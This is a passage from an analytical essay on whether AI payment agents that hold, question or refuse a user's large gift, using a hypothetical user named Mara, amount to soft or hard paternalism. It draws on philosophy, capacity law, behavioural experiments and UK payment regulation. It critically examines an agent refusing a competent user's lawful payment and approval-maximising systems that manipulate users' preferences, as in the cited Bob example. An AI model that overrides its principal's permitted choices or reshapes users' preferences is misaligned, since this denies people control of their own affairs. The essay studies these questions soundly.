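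What she says afterwards can still be evidence about the original choice. If she tells the agent that someone from the movement sat beside her and dictated the instruction, that is a reason to think it was not voluntary. The reason would be just as good if she were still furious about the hold, because it comes from the facts she reports.

### When the agent has shaped the approval

Later approval is even weaker evidence if the agent helped to produce it. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that after people choose, they often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If Mara cancels the gift during the hold, she could end up content because cancelling made her fonder of the house, but she might also have been content if the agent had paid at once and she had grown fonder of the movement.

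Carroll and colleagues show how this becomes a problem when developers train a system to maximise approval. The usual mathematical model of an AI system's choices has one fixed reward function, which scores each action. In theirs, the function depends on the person's "cognitive state", written $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's own actions can change. Over $H$ steps, the total score is

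$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what the system does. A developer has to decide whose judgement to use for $\theta$: the person's at the start, at each moment, or at the end.

Carroll and colleagues give the toy example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Before he is converted, Bob rates being shown it at −100. Afterwards, he rates each further showing at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's judgement at the time, the total is −100 after one showing, zero after two and positive from the third, so converting him is the best policy over three or more showings. If it uses only his final judgement, converting him is the best policy even when there is a single step. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence. They think that a common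 way of training chatbots, on people's ratings of answers they have already read, comes close to it.

Using Bob's initial judgement would protect him as he is now, but it would not protect a Bob who had started out as a conspiracy theorist. The system would keep him one and push him back if he drifted away. Version D does something similar when it measures Mara's answers against last year's. A system that follows someone's initial preferences may also change them. In another example, a man longs to be a poet, and a system that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he comes to hate.

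Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find flaws in all of them. The most cautious allows only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as not having the system. Often the only such policy is to do nothing. For a payment agent, it is unclear what counts as doing nothing. If Mara would otherwise have opened her banking app and paid, paying leaves neither version of her worse off than having no agent, while holding the payment makes her present self worse off. If she had no other way to pay, doing nothing would leave the money where it was, as her earlier self wanted.

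These small invented models assume that the system knows exactly what people want and how that will change. The researchers argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the conflict remains even with perfect knowledge. They also think it would be useful to represent people's preferences about how an AI system may influence them, which their model cannot do directly. An advance authorisation can supply some of that information, because in it Mara says what the agent may do if her preferences change.

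Kanwal and Tran try to deal with manufactured approval by adding separate limits. One caps how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. Another forbids the system from increasing the factual errors behind those preferences. Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the cap and the choice of baseline open, and they present the framework as a sketch. In Mara's case, the first limit would count against a hold that came with daily pictures of houses for sale, even if she ended up delighted with her new kitchen.

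In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that any set of preferences, past or present, is the right target once values really change. Their ideal is a good assistant, who lets a person's values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. They also think that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. This would favour holding Mara's gift only if she still has the values she had last year. If her values have changed, the request may express her current ones.

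### Consent in versions B and C

Version C avoids the charge of paternalism only if the user authorised it in advance. If Mara gave a valid authorisation, the agent may keep holding the money while she protests, provided that she accepted a cancellation period at least as long as the hold. If she didn't, the agent acted paternalistically on the first two days, and her gratitude on the third doesn't change that. A developer who believes that most people would want the hold can offer it during setup and leave it off for those who don't choose it, because switching it on for everyone would impose it on people who would have refused.

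Version B can work without an earlier promise, because Mara can consent while the hold is running. If she knows about the override, can easily use it and decides not to, she is choosing to wait. Her silence isn't consent if she hasn't seen the message, so a hold that begins while she is asleep has no consent behind it until she wakes up and reads about it. If she had authorised B in advance, using the override would not go against that decision, since she asked for a hold she could end.

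Mara's approval after either version can authorise a future hold, though not the three days that have just passed. When the hold is over, the agent can ask her whether she wants the same arrangement next time, and on what terms.

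## Does the check test how the choice was made, or what was chosen?

Suppose Mara never agreed to any check. A developer whose agent holds her payment for her own good can call the hold soft paternalism only if its purpose is to find out whether something went wrong when she made the choice. If the agent stops her because her new priorities look worse than her old ones, it is judging what she chose. Value-stability checks make it hard to tell whether the agent is testing how she decided or judging what she chose, because their designers measure what Mara values and treat the result as evidence of how she decided.

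### What can go wrong with a choice

Feinberg's list of what makes a choice less than fully voluntary is close to Grill's. Arneson summarises Feinberg's list as coercion or duress, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, bad reasoning, and a lack of careful consideration.

An agent could check for all five defects without having a view on houses or movements. It could ask whether somebody is telling Mara what to type, and whether she has slept since the weekend retreat. If she believes that the movement runs a children's hospital, it could check whether that is true. It could also ask whether she has worked out that £40,000 is most of her savings, and whether she decided over several evenings or in the queue for coffee.

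Feinberg also connected voluntariness with values. In a passage of *Legal Paternalism* that Ben-Moshe quotes in *Internal and External Paternalism*, he wrote that choosing by deliberation takes time, information and a clear head, and that actions chosen this way represent a person faithfully because they "express his settled values and preferences". If so, an unsettled value might be a sixth defect, or only a sign of one of the other five.

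### The argument from instability

A designer who wants to count it as a defect can argue as follows:

1. A fully voluntary choice expresses the chooser's settled values.
2. Mara's devotion to the movement is three weeks old, so it is not settled.
3. Her choice to give the money may therefore not be voluntary enough for others to have to respect it.
4. Soft paternalism permits temporary interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary.
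5. So a check on the gift is soft paternalism.

The argument has some appeal, because most people have said of a friend "this isn't like her" and been right. But the first two premises show only that the gift is not *fully* voluntary. Hardly any choice is, and Feinberg asked only that a choice be voluntary enough. The last step is also too strong, because the fourth premise covers only interference meant to find something out. Whether a particular check fits that description depends on its design.

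The word "settled" is ambiguous too. A value can be settled because someone has held it for years, or because she has made up her mind. A woman who accepted a marriage proposal last night may have no doubts left. Software can use dates to measure how long someone has held a value. But the second sense seems closer to what Feinberg meant, since in his passage he presents settled values as something that careful deliberation brings out, and a person can deliberate carefully about something new.

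### Choices that break the link

Arneson calls it an exaggeration to claim that fully voluntary choices uniquely reflect a person's settled values. People sometimes voluntarily act against those values. A man who has saved all his life, and still believes in saving, might spend a month's pay on one bottle of wine out of curiosity. Nobody has forced or misled him, and he knows what it costs.

Mara could be in the same position. She might tell the agent, "The house still matters most to me, but I want to do this once." Version D would pay, because her answers match last year's. It would refuse only if she had come to rank the movement first and was acting on that ranking. If the purpose of D is to make sure that her choices express her values, it should refuse in the first case and pay in the second.

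Arneson's other point is that a person's settled values may include a liking for snap decisions and a dislike of careful thought. He imagines someone who decides on impulse to race his car along a windy, foggy road. The driver is acting in character, may want to be that sort of person, and may stand by the decision even if it ends badly. The decision scores low on Feinberg's scale because he barely considered it, yet the values behind it are as stable as anyone's. If Mara had emptied her savings account for a new cause every spring since she was nineteen, an agent comparing this year's gift with her past behavior would find nothing unusual, though the gift might be as hasty as all the others.

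Changes of mind are a bigger problem for the argument, because every settled value was once new. If voluntary choices had to express settled values, nobody could voluntarily act on a new value for the first time. A new vegetarian would have to wait for some unspecified period before ordering a meatless lunch counted as a voluntary choice. Kanwal and Tran describe a tendency for people to value an option more once they have chosen it, so waiting might not help. An agent that blocks the first acts on a new value removes one way the value could settle.

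A gradual change can also look sudden in the record. Suppose Mara began reading the movement's books in January, argued about them with her sister all summer, and joined three weeks ago. Suppose instead that she went to a single meeting three weeks ago, with loud music and no sleep, and had joined by the next morning. Questions about pressure, mistakes and haste would distinguish these two histories, but the date she joined is the same in both.

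Long-held values can be the product of pressure. Suppose a woman's husband has controlled the household for twenty years, and she has learned to put his wishes first. Her answers about what matters to her stay the same from year to year. If she then asks the agent to open an account in her own name, an agent that looks for instability would question that request after carrying out every instruction that reflected her husband's influence.

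Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as about which ones they end up with. They cite the view that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because those affected cannot correctly understand why they want what they want. On the same view, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable. How long someone has held the resulting preference makes no difference, and the woman with the controlling husband may have held hers for many years.

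### When instability is a reason to ask

A defender of value-stability checks can concede that a new value is not itself a defect and still make the good reply that it is sometimes a symptom of one. Mania, fraud and group pressure can all show up first as a sudden change in what someone says is important. If a careful customer whom a bank clerk has served for thirty years suddenly asks for all his money in cash, the clerk has reason to ask whether anyone is waiting for him outside.

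This makes the first premise a rule of thumb and the third a reason to wonder whether the gift is voluntary enough. The strength of that reason depends on how reliably the agent can measure the change and how much voluntariness a gift of this size requires. Still, given the fourth premise, a short inquiry prompted by a sudden change can be soft paternalism.

Even if this reply is right, once the agent has asked, it has to look for defects in how the choice was made. Suppose Mara answers that she has been thinking about this since January, that nobody is with her, and that she knows she is giving away most of what she has. She also still ranks the movement above the house. The agent learns nothing from that last answer, because it already knew her ranking and asked because of it. If the agent counts the ranking against her again, her other answers could never have made any difference.

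So an odd new value has to pass if the agent finds nothing wrong with how she came to act on it. In a note to *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg observed that perfectly rational people can have desires that other perfectly rational people judge unreasonable. He concluded that one unreasonable desire "can hardly be strong evidence of general irrationality".

A soft paternalist may examine what a value rests on only to check for a factual error. Arneson points out that, on Feinberg's account, a person may want something for its own sake only because she believes something false, and others may then restrain her until they have corrected the belief. If Mara loves the movement because she thinks it runs a children's hospital, but it doesn't, the agent can send her the movement's published accounts. If she reads them and still wants to give, she is no longer giving because of that mistake, and the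 agent has no further grounds to intervene over the hospital.

### A mistake by whose standards?

D's designers might object that they are comparing Mara with herself, not holding her to anybody else's values. Ben-Moshe gives the most careful version of this defence by distinguishing two standards by which someone's judgement about what matters might be mistaken.

One standard is external to the person. For example, a physician might give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it, on the grounds that society generally regards such religious beliefs as mistaken. The other standard is internal and consists of the person's own judgements under suitable conditions. Ben-Moshe describes these as the judgements of a "true self" or an "ideal self". The true self consists of the fairly stable commitments that a person holds most strongly and that are most central to her outlook. The ideal self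 is the same person with a fuller imagination or more coherent views. Evidence about the true self usually comes from the person's past, while evidence about the ideal self concerns what she would come to think.

His main example is Mr R., a married father of three who lands on his head in a riding competition. He is paralysed from the neck down and will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier he had considered this kind of accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse, because the trauma has left him thinking in terms that are not his own.

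Ben-Moshe argues that the intern's position is easier to justify than the physician's because it defends something Mr R. himself values. He suggests that this "internal paternalism" can count as soft if the definition of softness is slightly expanded. But he acknowledges that Mr R. is competent and that his decision is not distorted in the ways Feinberg listed. Keeping him on the ventilator is therefore hard paternalism in Feinberg's sense.

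D would probably not qualify even under the new definition. Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easiest to justify when the person could come to accept the standard by deliberating. If Mr R. talks his situation through at length and still wants to die, his physicians should accept that this may be what he really values. D never accepts that Mara's choice may be what she really values. Ben-Moshe also wants physicians who interfere to know the patient well, or consult someone who does, and to deliberate with him at length. He warns them against projecting their own values onto the patient and reminds them that a person's core commitments may have changed. D's designers ruled out that last possibility in advance. They also assumed that a savings goal is one of Mara's core commitments, although her one remark about a deposit is weak evidence for that.

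They might fall back on saying that they are only helping Mara get what she wants, but D holds back the money because of her end itself. The defense would be true if they were correcting her means and not her ends or, as Dworkin puts it in a passage that Ben-Moshe quotes, mistakes about facts and not mistakes about values. For example, if Mara wants to feed homeless people and the movement spends its income on a private jet, the gift is a poor means to her end, and the agent would be correcting her means by telling her so.

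Correcting a person's means can still be hard paternalism. Mara may know about the jet and want to give anyway, perhaps because the Tuesday meetings have made her happy. If an agent then sent her money to an efficient soup kitchen, it would serve her original goal but override a voluntary choice.

### What the law asks about capacity

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets rules for how doctors, courts and others judge whether someone can make a decision for herself, including decisions about money and medical treatment. They must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it, and they must take all practicable steps to help her decide before they treat her as unable to. They may not treat anyone as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". The word "merely" leaves room for an unwise decision to prompt an assessment, but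 the decision alone does not establish that the person lacks capacity.

*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes two stages of the assessment. The assessor first asks whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. If she can't, the assessor asks whether an impairment of her mind or brain is the cause. Both stages concern one decision at a time, so a person may be able to make a simple decision but not a complicated one. At neither stage does the assessor ask how long she has held her values. Mara would very probably pass if she could explain what the gift will do to her finances.

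American bioethics has given values a more explicit role. In *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report on informed consent, a US presidential commission held that some patients cannot make choices that reflect and promote their own goals and values, in some cases because age, incapacity or inexperience has left those goals and values insufficiently developed. This does not support a stability test, because having too few values to decide with is different from having new ones. Mara has had two clear priorities within a year, and either is enough to decide by.

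According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, most writers on capacity think that a person must also appreciate the significance of the decision, not just understand the facts. She must recognise that the decision really is hers to make, and that her own life, values and future are at stake. An agent could reasonably check for this by writing, "You will have about £6,000 left and you can't get this money back. Is that all right?" A reply such as "Yes, I'll rent for a few more years" shows that she has taken it in, though a reply wouldn't have to mention housing to show this.

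### A patient who decided with the stimulator off

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a Dutch case in which doctors had to work out how to consult a man whose state of mind changed with the settings of his brain stimulator. He was 62 and was being treated for advanced Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, which delivers a current through electrodes implanted in the brain. Three years after the operation, the stimulation was making him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated idea of his own importance, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions.

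When the doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement returned, but his movement worsened so much that he was bedridden. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) later recalled that the range of workable settings had narrowed as the disease progressed, and by this time no setting let him both think clearly and move adequately. He could live in a nursing home, lucid and severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward, manic and able to move. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they judged him competent in that condition. He chose the stimulation and the ward, so he was legally committed to a psychiatric hospital.

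His doctors timed the question for when he could reason, then accepted his answer, even though it meant giving up his competence for the foreseeable future. They could easily have argued that a man who chooses mania can't be thinking clearly, and kept asking until he chose the nursing home.

The doctors also did not have to establish whether the patient was his real self with or without stimulation. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that he may have felt authentic when stimulated and alienated when not. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this reading speculative because it rests on her interpretation of the case, not on any known statement by the patient. The doctors' reason for following his decision does not depend on whether she is right.

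Mara's case is harder in one respect, because she was competent both last year and today. Meier and D'Sa discuss an invented patient in a similar position, Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. She passes the legal test whether the device is on or off. With it on, her mood is low and she prefers a simpler operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels more confident about a longer operation that might remove it.

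Meier and D'Sa suggest that clinicians offer such patients the chance to decide in both states, and they list five ways to proceed if the answers differ. Each of them has a rough counterpart for Mara:

- Clinicians could follow the answer that a patient gives in her usual state. For Mara this would favour last year's priority for now, and the movement's if she is still a member in five years.
- They could follow the latest answer, as the law does for competent patients. Mara's agent would pay.
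- They could follow the earliest answer, which is what D does. Meier and D'Sa note that this would require a new legal mechanism, because an earlier competent decision cannot bind a patient who is still competent.
- They could record a patient's reasons word for word in one state, show them to her in the other, and ask whether she wants to reconsider. Version A comes close to this if the agent quotes what Mara said last year.
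- They could redesign the options until she picks the same one in both states. An agent might suggest that Mara give £5,000 now and decide about the rest in the spring.

Each has drawbacks. The fourth takes a lot of time, and because the device is always either on or off, Ruth has no neutral state from which to compare the two sets of reasons. The fifth can leave her with hardly any choice. Meier and D'Sa decline to pick one, because that would require taking sides on what authenticity is and what makes someone the same person over time. D's designers have taken sides on both questions without Mara being part of the discussion.

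Meier and D'Sa are also firm that clinicians may tell a competent patient about the device's effects, discuss them and recommend a second look, but may not insist on one. A patient who declines keeps her right to decide. Having a stimulator does not rebut the presumption of capacity either. Joining a lawful movement seems a weaker ground for doubting someone's capacity than brain stimulation, so Mara should be able to ignore her agent's question and still have her payment made.

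### The symmetry test

A developer can sincerely say that its check flags only sudden changes in a user's values when in practice it flags changes the developer dislikes. One way to test for this is to reverse the direction of the change and keep everything else the same.

Ben-Moshe thinks that if a Jehovah's Witness suddenly agrees to a blood transfusion, others have some reason to question whether the choice is fully autonomous, because it is so uncharacteristic. Many doctors would simply be relieved and give the transfusion. But a doctor who would question a sudden refusal and not a sudden acceptance is responding to the medical merits of the decision, even if she says her concern is the patient's values.

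Suppose instead that Mara told the agent last year that the movement came first, left it three weeks ago, and now wants to put £40,000 into a pension she can't touch for twenty years. The change is as abrupt as in the original case, the sum is the same, and she could regret it just as much. If the agent holds the gift but not the pension payment, it is not responding to instability.

The mirror case has to match the gift in the ways that matter. Comparing the gift with a transfer to an ordinary savings account would be unfair, because she could reverse the transfer the next morning, and soft paternalists have always given weight to irreversibility. Locking the money away for twenty years is a closer comparison, although the money will still be hers at the end.

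Developers can run the same test on their logs. They would select customers whose stated priorities changed about equally fast, match them by the size and reversibility of the payment, and group them by whether they had become more or less cautious. They would then compare how often each group was checked and what share of those checked passed. Suppose 95% of the checked customers who had become more cautious passed, but only 40% of those who had become less cautious did. Unless something else explained the gap, whether an answer counted as satisfactory would depend on what the customer wanted to do.

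A check that tests only for pressure could still stop more gifts of savings than transfers into a locked pension, because fraudsters probably press more people to hand their savings over. The developer would therefore need to compare customers with similar signs of pressure or error. If the gap disappears, the check was responding to those signs. If customers who give equally good answers are still stopped more often when they are making a gift, the check is responding to what they chose.

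Version A passes if the agent asks its question as readily when Mara is leaving the movement as when she is joining it. The question can also reveal a real defect, since she might reply that someone is dictating her messages. But as designed, A would pay even then, so it is better at giving her a chance to think than at protecting her from coercion.

In B and C, the pass rate is little help in detecting bias. Everyone who waits 72 hours gets the payment, whatever they value, so any bias would have to be in what starts the hold. The developer should therefore compare how often holds begin in each direction. Waiting deals with haste and excitement, but it doesn't help with a false belief unless somebody corrects that belief in the meantime. The hold is also the same length whether Mara has been reading since January or joined that morning, although in B she can end it early.

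As its designers describe it, D might pass the symmetry test, because it compares this year's answers with last year's whichever way they have changed. It would also refuse to put a former member's money into her pension until she ranked the movement first again. The designers may find that absurd and add an exception for sensible changes, but D would then be applying their idea of what is sensible. If they leave the rule as it is, D treats both women alike but is still hard paternalism, because neither can use her savings until she gives last year's answer.

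## How much the check costs the principal

Even a check that looks only for pressure, mistakes and haste burdens the person it stops. Mara may lose ten seconds of her evening or her only chance to make the gift. The size of that burden determines whether the check is libertarian or coercive. It depends partly on the check's design and partly on Mara's circumstances, which the agent may know nothing about.

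### From a notice to a refusal

The scale runs from a notice Mara can ignore, at the libertarian end, to a refusal she can't get around, at the coercive end.

| Check | What Mara must do to go ahead | What it is likely to cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: the agent pays and points out that this was most of her savings | Nothing | A few seconds of reading |
| Question (version A) | Reply | A minute, some disclosure, and a hint that somebody doubts her |
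| Delay with override (version B) | Find the override and use it | Some effort, or up to 72 hours if she misses the message |
| Fixed delay (version C) | Wait | 72 hours, and any deadline that falls within them |
| Refusal with alternatives (version D, if she can use her banking app) | Pay without the agent | More effort, and a verdict on her priorities |
| Refusal with none (version D, if only the agent can pay) | Change her answers | The gift, or her honesty |

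This order is only approximate, because the burdens differ in kind. An hour's wait may bother Mara less than having to explain to software why she no longer wants a house. A flat refusal can also be less of a burden than a hold. If the agent refuses, she can pay through her banking app in two minutes, but during a hold she may be afraid to, because £40,000 could leave her account twice.

The disclosure a check requires is harder to measure than the time it takes. To answer a question about her values, Mara has to tell a company something about her beliefs, and the company may keep her reply. For some people this is the largest burden. The woman with the controlling husband could dismiss a question about her new account with one tap, but if it appears on a tablet they share, he may see it before she does.

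An override doesn't spare Mara from being judged either. It ends the wait, but by then the agent has already implied that she may not know her own mind. She might shrug this off once, but if it happens every time she gives to the movement, she may start paying in cash to avoid the check.

Under Version D, Mara can get her money in ten seconds by falsely typing that the house comes first. If she answers honestly, she can't get it. The check therefore barely delays customers who are willing to lie, and it gives people with new convictions a reason to hide them.

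### When 72 hours amounts to a refusal

If the movement plans to spend Mara's gift next year, a three-day hold will do little more than irritate her. But suppose the movement has to pay for a meeting hall by noon on Friday. Mara gives the order on Thursday morning, the hold ends on Sunday, and by then someone else has bought the hall. The agent's log shows a delayed payment, but for Mara's purposes the delay had the same effect as a refusal.

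The harm from a delay therefore doesn't rise steadily with its length. In this example, the first day does no harm, she loses the hall in the next hour or two, and the remaining days do no further harm. A developer that reports only the average length of its holds will miss this. Delaying a small payment can also do harm, since a £60 coach ticket to see a dying father may be more urgent than a £40,000 donation.

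The agent could ask Mara whether she has a deadline. This would help with the hall, but fraudsters often invent deadlines, so her answer would not show whether anyone was pressuring her.

Every check on the scale is more burdensome when the principal depends on one agent. If Mara pays most of her bills herself, she can respond to a refusal by going back to an app she used yesterday. If the agent has run her finances for three years, she may have forgotten the password, and she may normally rely on the agent to recover it. She could switch to another company's agent, but it would lack information about her accounts and habits, and it might run on the same underlying model and stop her at the same point.

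The small burdens of checking also add up as a user relies on an agent for more tasks. A one-minute question is trivial when a bank asks it once a year. An agent that handles Mara's money, messages, travel and calendar could ask one ten times a week, which would take her nearly nine hours a year.

### The case for an easy exit

Thaler and Sunstein built libertarian paternalism around making it easy to opt out. An employer that enrols all its staff in a pension plan will be wrong about some of them, such as someone who ought to pay off a high-interest debt first. It may even have chosen the plan for bad reasons. If opting out takes one short form, the people for whom the plan is wrong can leave without the employer having to identify them, and its mistake does them little harm.

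This argument is strongest where the planner knows least, so it is a good argument for version B. Mara knows whether she has been thinking about the movement since January or since Saturday, but the agent can't tell. The override lets her act on what she knows.

An exit has to be easy in practice, however, and companies are good at making exits difficult. Thaler and Sunstein call friction that obstructs people "sludge", such as having to phone during office hours to cancel a subscription that took one click to start. Sunstein also uses the word for the forms and queues people face when claiming benefits they are entitled to, and has argued that these burden people who are ill, old, poor or short of time the most. He accepts that some friction is useful, for instance when it prevents fraud or slows down a rash decision.

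Version B turns into sludge if the override is four menus deep, or if Mara has to type "I am acting against my own values" before it works. A developer may end up building this without malice, because each override looks like a failure of the product. One way to detect sludge is to compare the effort of cancelling the gift with the effort of confirming it. If cancelling takes one tap and confirming takes six screens, the agent is pushing Mara to cancel, even if its designers say the choice is hers.

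UK regulation makes a similar distinction for payment firms. Under the rules explained in the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), firms must include "appropriate friction" to give customers a chance to understand the risks, but must also make sure customers do not face "unreasonable barriers". People will often disagree about whether a given screen is appropriate friction or an unreasonable barrier.

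### Conly's case for closing the exit

The exit protects the user's autonomy, but Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* that autonomy is worth less than people suppose, and not enough to make up for what they lose when others leave them to their own choices. She thinks that people reason badly, and that those who let others hurt themselves irreparably out of respect for autonomy show less respect for human value than they claim.

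Conly argues that people's choices often defeat goals they already have, so preventing a choice can serve those goals better than allowing it. She is not proposing that governments tell people what to want. On her view, an easy exit looks weak, because the people who most need stopping can use it just as easily. Even if Mara hasn't slept since the retreat, she can still find the override in version B.

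The main reply is that serving people's own goals does not keep a planner neutral, because people have several goals and weigh them against one another. Someone who values both health and pleasure and eats fried food every day may have misjudged the risk, or she may have judged it correctly and put pleasure first. If a government stops her in the second case, it uses only values she holds but replaces her weighting of them with its own. Critics who make this reply can still accept coercion where a person endangers her health purely through an error of reasoning, but they insist on a definition of "error" narrow enough that taking the risk does not always count as one.

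The reply works well against version D, which never lets Mara put the movement first, but less well against version C, which only makes her wait. A follower of Conly could defend C as protecting whatever goals Mara turns out to have on Friday, if waiting does improve decisions and the missed deadlines do no more harm than the mistakes it prevents would have done. Even then, Conly's argument is about governments, whose bans apply to everyone and are open to public argument, while Mara's hold comes from a company and applies only to her.

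### Steering that is cheap to resist

Easy exit also has critics who value autonomy more than Conly does. The Oxford philosopher Koralus argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) that leaving every option open is not enough when an AI system steers people's choices on a large scale. Even in the pension example, employees who never look at the form would have to spend time on it to get their choice back, but they get that form only once per job. An agent that someone uses for almost everything could steer thousands of decisions, and nobody has time to opt out of them all.

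Personalised steering is also hard for the public to see. Anyone can read the warning label on a sugary drink and complain about it, but customers who each receive different messages have no shared experience to argue about. Koralus adds that people discover what they value partly by making decisions. A system that shapes enough of those decisions may also shape the standards people use to judge the system and to decide whether to keep using it.

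Suppose Mara's agent sends her a gentle notice whenever she spends money on the movement but none when she looks at houses. She can dismiss each notice in a second. After a year, she may drift back toward buying the house, even though each notice measured separately would have seemed a negligible burden. The scale of burdens should therefore account for the cumulative effect of repeated checks, because it currently measures only how hard it is to resist a single one.

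Koralus proposes that AI systems should behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure the student has faced the main questions in the area but doesn't try to win the student over to a view. The student may answer differently from the tutor and still do well. On this account, a judgement is your own if it would survive an appropriate range of questions, no matter who raised them.

Koralus points out that asking a question doesn't by itself guarantee a more considered choice. In his example, a hungry man in a hurry would order fish and vegetables, even if he stopped to think. Then the delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today. He worries about missing out and picks something else, for a reason he would reject on reflection. Asking Mara "Have you seen how many people regret gifts like this?" would influence her in the same way. "Is there anything you'd want to sort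 out before the money goes?" leaves her room to remember that her rent is due, or to answer no.

Open questions take longer to answer than yes-or-no prompts and require the person to disclose more. Koralus accepts that nobody can consider every question, and that trying to leads to paralysis. He writes that someone having a lovely dinner with friends need not ask whether there is another table somewhere with even lovelier friends. An agent that followed his advice would therefore have to ask sparingly. To keep the burden on Mara low, it would also have to make the payment if she ignored the question.

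Koralus also wants users to own and control their AI systems, with privacy strict enough to protect freedom of thought. These protections may matter more to Mara than the questions do, since they would directly reduce the harms of disclosure and dependence. If she owned and controlled the agent, she could switch the check off. Koralus only outlines such a system, and he admits that designing it would be difficult.

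### What people impose on strangers

Economists have tested how far people will go to restrain someone else for that person's own good.

In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) recruited 8,004 American adults and matched each with an online worker who was about to choose between a certain $4 bonus and a gamble with an even chance of $10 or nothing. The workers had the odds wrong and would choose the gamble, but they would have preferred the $4 if they had understood. The participants knew this. Some could tell the worker the true odds, and others could take the choice away and assign the $4.

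Both interventions left the worker with the $4. Of the participants who could supply the information, 86% to 88% did so, but only 30% to 34% of those who could remove the choice removed it. The rates were similar whether the worker had miscalculated the odds or had received false information about them.

Because the workers were acting on a factual mistake, even removing the gamble would have been soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense. Most people still declined to remove it, although they knew what the worker really wanted and had no gentler remedy. Mara's agent knows much less about her. But the sums in the experiment were small, and people might be more willing to block a ruinous mistake than one over a few dollars.

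A second experiment, which brought the total to more than 14,000 participants, found much the same gap. Another group had to pick a bonus for the worker, and about 70% picked the $4. From this, Bartling and colleagues estimated that 34.4% of participants were libertarian paternalists, who would help the worker only in ways that left the choice open. Another 52.9%, whom they call welfarists, cared only about which bonus was better for the worker. A third of the welfarists thought the gamble was better, so some of the opposition to removing it came from people who didn't especially value freedom of choice.

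Waiting periods fall between information and removal. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, had 2,702 Americans make rules for a stranger who was going to play a risky game. The player sees 25 boxes and earns $20 for each one opened, but one box, placed at random, wipes out all the winnings. Every rule-maker could cap the number of boxes the player might open. They were in four groups, which differed in when the player would decide:

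- For 639 rule-makers, the player decided on the spot.
- For 717, the player had to wait a day first.
- For 656, the player decided on the spot but could revise the decision a day later.
- The remaining 690 chose whether the player would decide on the spot or wait a day.

The rule-makers had reason to take their choices seriously, because Grossmann later applied four of their rules, one from each group, to real players. On average, they thought a player should open 9.6 boxes but set the cap at 17.5, so players could open many more boxes than the rule-makers thought best. About a third set no cap at all. Caps this loose may explain why most people in this experiment were willing to restrict a stranger, while most people in the bonus experiments were unwilling to remove a choice altogether.

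Of the 690 who could impose the wait, 38.7% did. They did not relax the cap in return, even though a player who has slept on the decision seems to need less protection. Their average cap was 17.8 boxes, compared with 17.6 among those who let the player decide on the spot. Because the wait came on top of the cap, more players faced some restraint. In the group that could also impose a wait, 78.0% used a cap, a wait or both, compared with 67.9% who restrained the player in the group that could set only a cap.

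Rule-makers whose players had to wait anyway were no more lenient than the first group. The two groups' average caps differed by a third of a box, and Grossmann calculated that the data were about 12 times more probable if the wait had no effect on caps than if it had one. Yet the rule-makers predicted that players who had a day to think would open about one box fewer, which was closer on average to the number the rule-makers considered ideal.

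For developers, this suggests that a new, milder check may not replace a harsher one. A company that already refuses some payments might add a three-day hold and keep the refusals. Grossmann similarly warns governments that new policy instruments may increase the total burden of regulation. His game called for calm calculation, though, and the rule-makers lost nothing by combining the two rules. The wait didn't delay the players either, because their survey took two days whatever the rule-makers chose. Developers who have to answer to annoyed customers may be less willing to combine checks.

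Grossmann also concludes that Feinberg's criterion alone does not fully classify waiting periods as soft paternalism, which applies directly to version C. Supporters defend waiting periods as a way to prevent impulsive decisions, and that sounds like soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense. But a wait imposed on everyone also delays people who have already thought the matter through, interfering with their considered choice without giving them anything they lacked.

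### How banks and brokers hold payments

Banks and brokers can already delay some customers' transactions, under rules that limit the burden on the customer to different degrees. In the UK, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) let a payment firm hold a customer's payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order follows fraud or dishonesty by somebody else. The firm must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or another relevant party to find out whether it should pay. The hold may last only as long as this requires, and must end by the close of the fourth business day after the order arrives. *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*, by the law firm CMS, describes this as up to a further 72 hours, the same length as Mara's hold in version C.

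By the end of the next business day, the firm must also tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it, and anything she needs to do, unless telling her would be unlawful. It must cover any charges and interest she has to pay because of the delay, even if it never makes the payment.

The Financial Conduct Authority tells firms in its guidance that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, since even people with regular habits sometimes act out of character. Such a payment justifies further inquiry, but firms need an objective factual basis to hold it. They must make the payment as soon as they are satisfied, and may not simply wait for the fourth day. The regulator expects that firms will probably need staff whom customers can reach in person or by phone.

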